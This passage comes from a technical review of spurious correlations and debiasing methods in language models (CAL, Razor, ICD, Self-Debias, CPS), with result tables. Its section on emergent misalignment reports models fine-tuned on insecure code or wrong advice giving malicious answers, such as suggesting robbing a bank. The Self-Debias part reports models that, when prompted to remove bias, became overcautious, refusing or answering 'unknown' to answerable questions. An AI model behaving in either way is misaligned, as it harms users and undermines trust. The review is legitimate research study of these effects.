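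The vague wording also makes the drop harder to interpret. A person can have a birthplace, an occupation and an award, and a prompt that mentions only an "association" does not specify which one to give. In this dataset, the grammar may be the only clue to what is being asked, so an occupation is a reasonable answer to a prompt with the occupation pattern, even if the test's correct answer is a birthplace. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can tie answers to sentence patterns, but it probably overstates how much this would matter for clearly worded questions.

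The check on released models covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, OLMo-2 and Llama 4 Maverick. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with templates from the same area and 0.36 with templates from another. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 1.00 to 0.44. Shaib and colleagues could confirm that the training data included these tasks only for OLMo-2-7B, and they call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. On language inference, GPT-4o scored 0.89 when antonyms or random words replaced part of the instruction but only 0.44 with synonyms, which a reliance on grammar would not explain. They also report that associations of this kind can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

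### Insecure code and the same code as teaching material

A planted correlation can also affect behaviour far outside the training task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to programming, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Neither secure code nor insecure code in an educational setting had this effect, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

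Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers from any area made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

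The educational control is important because it keeps the code the same. If the code alone caused the misalignment, both versions of the data should have produced it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain the difference as a learned correlation between a task and a persona, meaning a consistent character that a model's answers can imitate. They write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as a sum over personas p:

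P(y|x) = Σ_p P(y|x,p) P(p|x)

A pretrained model can imitate many personas, and the prompt affects which one is likely. Every answer in the insecure-code data fits a persona that hides flaws from the user. Fine-tuning therefore makes this persona more probable, and on this account it does so even for unrelated prompts. Suppose the persona gives a harmful answer half of the time and the other personas never do. If its probability on an ordinary question rises from 0.1% to 40%, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 20%. When the code is teaching material, the answers instead fit a teacher persona, which does no harm on other prompts.

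This is a broader idea of a shortcut than a rule based on negation words or word overlap. The persona is a property that all the answers share, rather than a feature of the input. Because it never varies within the dataset, it has zero information gain, and an audit that counts how often features occur with each answer would miss it. The correlation appears only when the dataset is compared with other data, where people who write code are not usually trying to deceive anyone.

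The control may also change more than the persona. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who use this account to motivate a training method called GRASP, treat the task as identical in both versions. But insecure code helps someone who wants to teach or study security flaws and harms someone who wants a working program. The model may have learned from this difference between helping and harming a user, with no need for a separate persona. Inoculation prompting, a training method that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, relies on a similar change of context.

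### Evidence for the persona explanation, and its rivals

Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features. They found about ten features that became more active after training on wrong answers and that strongly affected misalignment. The most influential feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. They suggest that a model acquires such personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens them because they make those answers more probable.

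*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. This is good evidence that the features can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through one coherent character, since different features produced different kinds of misalignment and only a fifth of the candidate features caused any.

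*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues' results count against this as a complete explanation. They tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned, so a lack of safety training did not produce the effect by itself. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version did, although it had no safety training to lose.

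Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, explain emergent misalignment by similarity to the training data rather than by a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The further a prompt was from the data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed four original models to act evil, the correlation on a broader set of prompts averaged −0.08, but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69.

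Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content, for instance by turning medical advice into program functions that return the advice. The code format caused much less misalignment than the advice format, and they reported an average drop of 52.5%. A persona that applied equally to every prompt would not explain this difference.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and, for each model, chose the layer that gave the best result. Both choices tend to raise a correlation. The findings also fit a weaker persona account, because a persona's probability can vary with the prompt in the equation above. Distance predicts where misalignment will appear, but it does not explain why hidden flaws cause misalignment while teaching examples do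 not.

Some apparent effects may come from unintended differences in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. Bad advice made the model misaligned, about 40 good examples seemed to reverse this, and a second round of bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. Their result for one model does not settle how quickly misalignment can be reversed, since Wang and colleagues had also reported that GPT-4o recovered rapidly, after 35 training steps on secure code. It does show that a planted experiment loses its main advantage if the versions of the data differ in a second way.

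Vetter and colleagues tested whether natural text has the same effect. From a million web documents, they selected those that most strongly activated the persona features, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. They note that language models also wrote all the datasets previously known to cause emergent misalignment. The web documents lacked both the question-and-answer format and the language model's phrasing, so the experiment does not show which mattered. Either way, results from uniform, machine-written training data may not carry over to text that many people wrote for different purposes.

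### What decides which rule a model learns

Three factors help explain these results: how strongly the feature predicts the answer, how easy it is to learn, and how hard the intended task is for the model. A small calculation shows how strength and difficulty interact. Take a task with two equally common answers. Suppose a shortcut is right on a share c of the training examples, and the model's best attempt at the intended rule is right on a share a. If the two make mistakes independently, the loss is lowest when the model combines them. Where they disagree, it then gives the intended rule's answer a probability of

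a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + c(1 − a)]

With a = 0.8 and c = 0.9, this probability is 0.31, so the model usually follows the shortcut. If the correlation weakens to c = 0.6, the probability rises to 0.73. If the correlation stays at 0.9 but the model gets better at the task, with a = 0.99, it rises to 0.92. Rebalancing sets c to 0.5, which makes the probability equal to a. This removes the shortcut's influence but doesn't make the model better at the intended task.

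Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on strength. They varied the proportion of correct and incorrect answers in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Insecure code caused mild misalignment when it made up 75% of the data, whereas subtly wrong health advice needed only 25%. With as little as 5% of either, the model's persona feature became more active, although its answers still showed no misalignment. Testing only the answers can therefore miss the early stages of learning. Shuieh and colleagues' results also show that strength alone does not determine the harm, since raising the share from 10% to 90% was very harmful for some patterns and harmless for others.

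The clearest evidence that ease matters comes from Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with stars and moons. The network learned position, although shape predicted the label just as well. For language models, Wang and colleagues offer indirect evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in a few areas, and it became broadly misaligned. A score contains much less information than a written example, so they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

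Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest why a shared persona might be easy to learn. Each training example pushes the model's weights. If all N examples have the same persona, the persona's part of each push has the same direction, so its total grows in proportion to N. The parts that come from random differences between examples partly cancel out, so their total grows only with √N. They assume that the two parts can be separated in this way and that the persona's part is much larger than the task's, so the mechanism is possible but not demonstrated.

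There is less evidence on the difficulty of the intended task, because none of these experiments varies it while keeping the planted feature the same. The closest comparison is by Ravuru and Srivastava, who trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same biased inference data. RoBERTa was somewhat more accurate on SNLI and much more accurate on HANS, where the overlap shortcuts fail. The calculation predicts this for a higher value of a, although the two models also differ in their pretraining. In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, however, the drop was about as large at 13 billion parameters as at 1 billion. But if grammar was the only indication of which fact to give, a larger model had no better rule to learn.

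## Trials of debiasing by prompt and by prior knowledge

The easiest remedy for a shortcut is to tell the model not to use it. In-context debiasing does this through the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The prompt can state that word overlap is unrelated to entailment, or give a few solved examples in which the shortcut fails. Prior-knowledge debiasing is broader and covers any method, with or without training, that requires people to name the bias or its form in advance.

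Sun and colleagues justify ICD, their rewriting method, partly by the shortcomings of debiasing by prompt and by prior knowledge. They object that a prompt leaves the shortcut in the weights, that a model can handle only a few warnings at once, and that people cannot list every bias. The evidence is stronger for some of these objections than for others.

### How CAL turns errors into a warning

Du and colleagues designed causal-guided active learning (CAL) so that nobody would have to list the biases. It starts from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the network. For each example, CAL takes the hidden state of the last token at the top layer. It then collects pairs of examples i and j for which

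S(H_i, H_j) > τ and Y_i ≠ Y_j

Here H is the hidden state, S is the cosine similarity, τ is a threshold and Y is the correct answer. The reasoning is that a model that had captured what determines the answer would not represent two texts almost identically when their answers differ, so whatever the two hidden states share is probably something else, such as a biased feature.

CAL keeps a pair only if the model answers at least one of the two examples correctly, because a model that gets both wrong may not have understood either. The model must also give both examples the same answer and assign a low probability to the correct answer for the one it gets wrong.

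In one of two MNLI examples, the premise is that it is possible to seam 13 to 16 inches or more per second, and the hypothesis is that more than 13 is possible. In the other, the premise is "That was Robert Frost" and the hypothesis is "Robert Frost was a poet". Llama2-13B-chat, a 2023 model, answered "entailment" both times, but the correct label for the second is "neutral". Du and colleagues attribute the error to word overlap. But Frost was a poet, so the model may have relied on that fact instead.

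To separate different biases, CAL compares the two hidden states position by position. It keeps the average where the two values are close, at about 15% of positions, and puts a zero everywhere else. It then compresses these vectors to two dimensions and clusters them. GPT-4 reads up to 500 pairs from each cluster, five at a time, and names their shared feature in the form "X is not related to Y". A second prompt condenses its answers into the three most frequent patterns.

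CAL can add a warning to the prompt based on the first two patterns of the largest cluster. Or it can add examples that the model got wrong as solved examples, with a note not to rely on biased information. Du and colleagues call these counterfactual examples, although they are existing items on which the supposed shortcut fails, not rewritten ones.

The procedure found several biases that researchers had previously identified one at a time. On data where a model judges which of two chatbot responses is better, it identified biases related to their position, length and format. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, it found seven of the nine known types of bias. It also produced new candidate patterns, such as speculative words like "perhaps" in MNLI hypotheses.

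Some of the steps are less reliable than the causal reasoning suggests. GPT-4 is told that the model relies on a bias and asked which one, so the bias is assumed to exist. One of the new patterns for chatbot responses was "the presence of specific details or a confident tone", but specific details can make a response better. The top-layer hidden state also largely determines the next token, so similar states tend to lead to the same answer, whatever the reason for it. A model that simply favoured "entailment" could therefore produce many pairs that pass the filters. The 10,000 to 30,000 pairs in each main experiment came from only 30 to 70 wrongly answered examples, because each can appear in many pairs.

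### What the warnings and counterexamples changed

Du and colleagues tested CAL on Llama2-13B-chat and Vicuna-13B, another model from 2023. The results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, where CAL found the patterns, and on HANS, the challenge set in which the overlap shortcuts fail half of the time:

| Prompt | Llama2, MNLI | Llama2, HANS | Vicuna, MNLI | Vicuna, HANS |
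|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.9% | 52.9% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Warning about biases that people had named | 67.2% | 55.0% | 69.6% | 55.0% |
| CAL's warning | 67.4% | 55.5% | 69.8% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary solved examples | 66.1% | 53.1% | 71.0% | 62.5% |
| CAL's counterexamples | 64.1% | 59.3% | 69.5% | 63.7% |

CAL's warning was about as good as the one that relied on human knowledge, which is an achievement for an automatic method, but neither moved Llama2's accuracy far from the 50% it would get by guessing. The counterexamples did more. Compared with ordinary examples, they raised Llama2's accuracy on HANS by 6.2 percentage points and lowered it on MNLI by 2 points. One would expect a model that relies less on overlap to lose some accuracy on MNLI, where overlap usually gives the right answer. But the counterexamples are also unusually hard items, and Du and colleagues did not compare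 them with wrongly answered items chosen at random, so it is unclear how much CAL's selection contributed. For Vicuna, ordinary examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement on HANS.

The gains were also concentrated in one of the three HANS shortcuts. With CAL's warning, Llama2's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.9% on lexical overlap, but only from 52.0% to 52.6% on subsequences, and it fell from 50.0% to 48.1% on constituents. Counterexamples also improved accuracy on subsequences, but accuracy on constituents was still only 49.2%.

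CAL needs access to hidden states, so it cannot identify biases in a closed model such as GPT-4. Du and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 the warnings they had derived from Llama2. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 65.1% to 67.8% on HANS and from 80.1% to 82.4% on MNLI, which suggests that warnings derived from one model's errors can help another model.

### Whether unchanged weights matter

Sun and colleagues argue that a prompt can suppress a bias but cannot, in theory, eliminate it. They do not measure this. The May 2025 version of their paper compares ICD with ordinary fine-tuning and with Razor, another rewriting method, but not with any prompt. CAL's scores do not provide that comparison either, because Du and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on MNLI first. A fair test would fine-tune one copy of a model on the original data and another on the rebalanced data, and add a warning about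 the bias to the first copy's prompt.

The objection is partly correct, because the shortcut returns whenever someone leaves out the warning. A counterfactual test could show whether it still affects answers when the warning is present. If adding a negation word to a film review raised the probability of "negative" by 20 percentage points without the warning and by 5 with it, the warning would only partly suppress the shortcut. If the rise were zero with the warning, the shortcut would no longer matter for anyone who used that prompt.

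Changing a model's weights is not guaranteed to eliminate bias either. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT on balanced groups, its average response to edits fell by 62%.

Leaving the weights alone also avoids a risk of fine-tuning on a few datasets, which can make a model worse at other tasks. Du and colleagues chose prompts for this reason. Sun was a joint first author of that paper, and most of the same researchers later developed ICD, which fine-tunes the model. The two papers therefore emphasise opposite risks, and only a direct comparison on unrelated tasks could show which is greater.

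### Several warnings at once, and warnings that go too far

Du and colleagues report that a prompt with more than two bias patterns could lower accuracy, even when each pattern helped on its own. Sun and colleagues cite this limit as a reason to prefer ICD. But Du and colleagues give no figures for the effect, and their claim is about Llama2-13B-chat, a small model by current standards. ICD balances only one feature per task, so its trial does not show that rewriting handles many biases better than prompting.

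There is better evidence that a warning can cause a different problem by making a model too cautious. UNQOVER tests for stereotypes with questions that the text does not give enough information to answer. BBQ has such questions too, but it also has questions that the text does answer. In one item about two families looking for a house, the text mentions that one of them uses housing vouchers, and the question is which family receives government benefits.

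CAL's standard warning raised Llama2's accuracy on UNQOVER only from 24.4% to 26.3%. Accuracy rose to 60.3% when Du and colleagues put the same bias patterns into a template from earlier work, which tells the model to choose "unknown" when it lacks information. Most of the gain therefore came from a hint about the answer, not from naming the bias. With GPT-4, CAL's warning raised accuracy on UNQOVER from 88.9% to 98.7% but lowered it on BBQ from 90.7% to 87.0%. The drop is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 3,000 questions. GPT-4 may have answered "unknown" to some questions that the text did answer, but Du and colleagues do not break down the errors.

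More recent models show a similar pattern when a prompt asks them to correct their own answers. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, tested this on four open models. The average in the table covers six tests of social bias and two of general reasoning:

| Model | Average | UNQOVER | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.4 → 63.7 | 83.9 → 82.2 | 91.2 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 → 70.9 | 93.9 → 97.0 | 90.6 → 63.7 |
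| Qwen3-8B | 77.5 → 64.0 | 97.3 → 95.4 | 95.2 → 91.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3 → 42.8 | 33.5 → 57.8 | 69.8 → 50.2 |

Two of the models scored higher on UNQOVER but much lower on BBQ, as one would expect if they had become more inclined to answer "unknown". Excess caution does not explain everything, since Llama's score on school maths problems also fell, from 81.8 to 67.2. Feng and colleagues observed that models prompted to remove bias often refused to answer or rewrote their answers incoherently, so invalid answers may account for some of the losses.

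Feng and colleagues also forced models to begin their reasoning with a stereotype, such as the claim that a chief executive needs to be dominant and that the male candidate is therefore suitable. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, the model then wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", which the researchers took as a sign that it had noticed the problem. It usually reached the biased conclusion anyway. Because forced openings are artificial, the researchers also examined 1,000 ordinary BBQ questions. Qwen3-8B got 89 of them wrong. Its reasoning relied on a stereotype in about 26 of these errors (29.2%), so most had some other cause.

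The Self-Debias method trains a model to make such corrections, starting from 20,000 annotated samples. In the first stage, the model learns to give an unbiased answer directly and also to produce one after seeing a biased draft and an instruction to revise it. The second stage compares a biased and an unbiased line of reasoning only from the step at which the stereotype appears, so that the sound steps before it incur no penalty. It also includes a term based on

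J = (Σr)² / (B Σr²)

where r is the margin by which the model has come to prefer the unbiased continuation of an example, and B is the number of examples in a batch. If four examples have equal margins, J is 1. If one has the whole margin and the others have none, J is 1/4. Training that raises J therefore keeps the model from improving only on the easy examples. In the last stage, the model generates its own corrections and learns from those that settle on a stable answer.

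The trained model averaged 80.6 after the first stage and 81.7 after the last, compared with 77.5 for the best of the original models. Prompting it to correct itself now raised the average by 0.3 to 0.5 points instead of lowering it, so nearly all of the improvement was already present in its first answers. This evidence all concerns stereotypes and general reasoning, so it does not show how self-correction would affect a shortcut based on word overlap.

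*Auto-Search and Refinement* (Xu, 2025) describes FaIRMaker, which searches automatically for phrases that reduce gender bias and trains a second model to turn them into instructions. Queries about gender get a debiasing instruction, while neutral ones get a prompt intended to improve performance. Xu reports less gender bias without harm to other tasks. This is evidence that debiasing prompts do not always lower scores, though the method targets a single bias that the researchers chose in advance.

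### Prompts that do not name a bias

If nobody knows the bias, a prompt can still encourage more careful reasoning. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave models eight solved examples in three forms. The first form had only the correct labels. In the second, GPT-4o had added an explanation of each correct label. The third had an explanation for every possible label, including the wrong ones, so that the model would argue for each label on a new item before choosing. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over four random selections of examples and test items:

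| Test set | Labels only | Correct label explained | Every label explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.0% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| HANS | 88.1% | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.7% | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 61.6% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| QQP | 83.7% | 82.8% | 78.9% |
| PAWS | 65.2% | 63.8% | 70.9% |

ANLI is an inference dataset built in three successive rounds to challenge models. Explanations helped there even when they covered only the correct label. On HANS and PAWS, the two sets that target a known overlap shortcut, explaining only the correct label slightly lowered accuracy. Explaining every label raised accuracy on PAWS by 5.7 points over labels alone but lowered it by 4.8 on QQP, the source of the solved examples. A greater tendency to answer "not a paraphrase" could produce the same pattern, because many PAWS pairs are not paraphrases. The results also varied by 3 to 4 points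 between selections of solved examples, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain. For each of the five models in the study, explaining every label gave the best results on at least six of the eight challenge sets.

Causal prompting is another approach that avoids naming the bias. It starts from the idea that a hidden bias U can affect both how a model represents an input X and which answer Y it gives, so that part of the link between X and Y is spurious. Front-door adjustment estimates the causal effect of X on Y through an intermediate variable M, or mediator:

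P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_m P(m|X) Σ_x′ P(Y|x′,m) P(x′)

The first factor is the effect of the input on the mediator. The inner sum is the effect of the mediator on the answer, averaged over possible inputs x′. The calculation works without knowing what U is, but only if the mediator carries the whole effect of X on Y and U does not directly influence the mediator.

Earlier methods used the model's chain of thought as the mediator. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks via Information-Gain Guided Front-Door Adjustment*, point out that the model writes this reasoning itself, so the hidden bias can influence it, which violates a condition of front-door adjustment. In one of their examples, GPT-4o-mini had to work out from a document when a party took control of the US Senate. The document gave the answer, January 2015, but also mentioned a bill the Senate had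 passed in 2010, and the model settled on 2010 in its reasoning.

Their own method uses sentences from the document as mediators. It scores a sentence s by how much it reduces a language model's uncertainty about the question q:

IG(q,s) = H(q) − H(q|s)

Here H is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns to the words of the question. If a sentence raises that probability from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻²⁸, its gain is 12 bits. The method presents the highest-scoring sentences as the main material in the prompt, has the model reason through the question several times, and uses the most common answer. ICD, by contrast, tries to reduce a feature's information gain to zero.

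Miao and colleagues report consistent improvements on questions that require combining facts from a document. But the theoretical support is thin, because their proof assumes that the mediator makes debiasing effective, which is close to what they set out to prove. A language model also computes the scores, so its biases can affect which sentences are selected. Because the score concerns the question rather than the answer, a sentence that only repeats words from the question could rank highly.

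Some causal prompting relies on prior knowledge. *Prompting Fairness* (2025) traces the paths by which social information in a prompt can affect a decision and proposes prompting strategies to regulate these paths, but someone must first decide which social information should not affect the decision.

### What Razor assumes

Razor rewrites training data without a list of biased words, and Sun and colleagues use it as a baseline for ICD. In *RAZOR*, Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024) call the method unsupervised and free of prior knowledge about biases. Sun and colleagues object that it assumes biases lie in individual tokens and needs a known set of labels. The definition of prior-knowledge debiasing used here includes knowing the form of a bias, so Razor belongs in that category.

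Razor first gives each token t in a document d a weight, which is higher if the token is frequent in the document but rare in the dataset:

S(t) = (n/|d|) × log(|D|/D_t)

Here n is the number of times the token occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length, |D| is the number of documents and D_t is the number that contain the token. Razor multiplies this weight by a vector for the token's position and averages the results into one vector per document. A document's shortcut score is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to the documents with other labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo then writes several new versions of the documents with the highest scores, and a second session checks that each version keeps its label. The version with the lowest score replaces the original. Razor repeats these steps until documents with different labels are as similar as possible by this measure.

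Razor needs a fixed set of labels because its score depends on a comparison with other labels. If every example had a different free-form answer, every other example would count as having another label, and the score would no longer separate one class from another. Razor's focus on tokens also limits it on paraphrase data, where the main bias is a relation between two sentences. For example, the harmless word "good" becomes a clue to the label when it appears in both questions.

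The formula has another weakness that Sun and colleagues' objection does not cover. A token's identity affects the document's vector only through its weight. If a rewrite replaced "not" with a word equally common in the dataset, the vector would stay the same. The score therefore measures where rare and common words occur in a document, and only indirectly which words go with which label.

Yang and colleagues tested Razor on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which claims containing a negation are often false. After rewriting, BERT's accuracy on a version of the test set without such clues rose from 64.1% to 66.7%, and RoBERTa's from 67.0% to 69.2%, with standard deviations of 1 to 2 points. When they trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on MNLI, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 74.1%, but the standard deviations were about 3 points.

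The number of negations in a sample of 500 rewritten claims fell by 36.2%. This does not show that negation had stopped predicting whether a claim is false. Suppose that 300 false claims and 100 true ones contain a negation. Removing the negation from 36% of each group leaves 192 false claims and 64 true ones with a negation, so three quarters of the claims with a negation are still false. This dataset would fail ICD's criterion.

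### Knowledge that the data do not contain

Sometimes only prior knowledge can settle which rule is right, although it is usually presented as a weakness of debiasing methods. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the AmbiMath dataset to demonstrate this in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. Each of its 200 examples has two inputs, y − 2 and y + 2, and the answer y. A model can add 2 to the first input or subtract 2 from the second, and both rules fit every example. On a test item with the inputs 17 and 5, however, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

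Each input fully determines the answer in training, so both have the same information gain, and the criterion cannot identify either as biased. Rewriting could break the tie by changing one input and keeping the answer the same, but someone would have to choose which input to change, and the wrong choice would teach the model the wrong rule.

Gao and colleagues supply the choice as a sentence in plain language, for example that the answer depends on the first input and not on the other. Their training method, contrastive prior steering (CPS), computes the loss on the correct answer in three versions of each example:

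L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

L₀ is the loss on the original example, L₊ is the loss when the prompt also states the correct principle, and L₋ is the loss when it states a misleading one. The constants λ and γ set the strength of the added terms. Because L₋ is subtracted, training makes the recorded answer less likely under the misleading principle. L₋ can grow without limit and could come to dominate the total, and Gao and colleagues limit the size of each update. The model sees neither principle in the main tests, so, as with inoculation prompting, a statement in the training prompt has to affect behaviour even when that statement is absent.

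The other two tasks had biases of a more familiar kind. In a medical task, the text included a suggested diagnosis that was right in 70% of the training examples with a suggestion, but misleading in the test. In the third task, the model had to recognise toxic comments, where mentions of gender can be a spurious clue. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Macro F1 is a score that counts toxic and harmless comments equally:

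| Training | AmbiMath, first input is right | AmbiMath, second input is right | Diagnosis with misleading suggestion | Toxic comments, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 34.7% | 37.0% | 0.761 |
| Correct principle in the prompt | 54.2% | 51.6% | 43.7% | 0.728 |
| Both principles in one prompt | 77.9% | 77.4% | 20.7% | 0.723 |
| Three versions, all with ordinary loss | 60.0% | 84.2% | 40.9% | 0.833 |
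| CPS | 96.3% | 100.0% | 45.2% | 0.864 |

AmbiMath provides the clearest support for CPS. Training on the same three versions but with a positive sign for L₋ did much worse, so the contrast between the principles mattered, not just their presence in the prompt. The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. Stating the correct principle during training raised accuracy on misleading diagnoses to 43.7%, only 1.5 points below CPS, although CPS did better on cases without a suggestion (68.2% against 64.0%). On toxic comments, training on all three versions with an ordinary loss, which does not indicate which principle is correct, produced about 70% of CPS's gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

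Gao and colleagues also found that CPS with a tenth of the toxic-comment data slightly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning with all of it. A correct sentence of prior knowledge can therefore replace a lot of data. However, in the AmbiMath results, the training data were the same in both columns and the model learned whichever rule the researchers had stated, so a mistaken principle would probably have taught the wrong rule just as effectively.

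## The information-gain rebalancing trial

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on instruction data rewritten with ICD. For comparison, they fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the original data and on data rewritten with Razor. On all nine tests outside the training datasets, both models scored higher with the ICD data than with the original data, by 0.1 to 8.1 percentage points. It is less clear why the scores rose, because the trial has no control that separates the effect of balancing from the other effects of rewriting.

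### How ICD rewrites a dataset

ICD begins with ordinary fine-tuning on the original data. CAL then searches the resulting model's hidden states for biased features, one task at a time. Sun and colleagues list three features for each task and balanced only the first:

| Task | Balanced feature | Other features that CAL found |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Word overlap between premise and hypothesis | Similar meaning; similar topic |
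| Paraphrase identification | Word overlap between the sentences | Similar syntax; similar keywords |
| Sentiment analysis | Negation words | Complex language; words such as "overcomes" or "tragic" |
| Question answering | Popularity of a person or place | A person's social prominence; nationality |

Turning CAL's list into features that a program can count takes some interpretation. For sentiment, CAL's entry is "presence of negative words", which could include "awful" and "dull" as well as "not". Sun and colleagues interpreted the entry as negation. The choice matters because "awful" usually expresses the reviewer's opinion, so a model should use it.

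ICD next sorts each feature into a few values. For inference, the three bins for word overlap and the three labels make nine groups. Here is an invented set of 3,000 pairs:

| | Low overlap | Medium overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Neutral | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Contradiction | 400 | 300 | 300 |

The data are balanced when all three labels have the same number of pairs in each column. Matching the first two rows to the third takes the fewest changes. This means moving 200 entailed pairs from high to low overlap and 100 neutral pairs from low to high. These moves determine how many examples ICD rewrites and the direction of each change.

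Llama 3.1 8B then rewrites the chosen examples, with a few sample rewrites in its prompt. A program calculates the new overlap or looks for negation words, and the model from the initial fine-tuning judges whether a person or place is well known. If the new text doesn't have the intended value, Llama rewrites the example again, with up to three attempts in total.

Some failed rewrites would do little harm. If each attempt succeeded only 40% of the time, about 22% of the planned rewrites would fail. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, adding negation to positive reviews at that failure rate would still cut the information gain from 0.12 bits to about 0.005.

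Finally, Sun and colleagues fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the rewritten data, so that it does not inherit shortcuts from the initial fine-tuning.

The criterion has a different meaning in question answering because popularity is a property of the answer rather than the input. Once ICD has sorted the answers into well-known and little-known, the feature and the answer are the same variable, and with equal numbers of each, the information gain between them is one bit instead of zero. In this task, ICD balances how often each kind of answer occurs.

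### Data and training

The training data combined LIMA, a collection of about a thousand prompts and responses, with 10,000 random examples from each of five datasets in Wei and colleagues' instruction collection: MNLI, QQP, SST-2, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Sun and colleagues say they limited the samples because they lacked time.

ICD left LIMA unchanged because LIMA's prompts are open-ended and CAL needs a standard answer to compare with the model's answer. The paper describes this as the method's main limitation and gives essay writing as an example. The trial's evidence therefore covers only tasks with a right answer, although people use chat models for many other tasks.

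The trial fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on data that Llama had rewritten. Both models were trained with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training made three passes through the data, with the same initial learning rate for both models. Each run took three or four hours on a single graphics processor.

Razor requires a fixed set of labels, so Sun and colleagues applied it to MNLI, QQP and SST-2 and left the question-answering data unchanged. For question answering, training with Razor is therefore nearly a repeat of ordinary fine-tuning.

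### The scores

The table shows the average percentage score over three runs, with test sets in order of their distance from the training data:

| Test set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, Razor | Llama, ICD | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, Razor | Gemma, ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution** | | | | | | |
| MNLI | 84.3 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| QQP | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
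| SST-2 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| SQuAD | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| TriviaQA | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| **Transfer** | | | | | | |
| SNLI | 71.2 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| MRPC | 75.3 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| IMDB | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| **Challenge** | | | | | | |
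| HANS | 69.4 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 67.0 |
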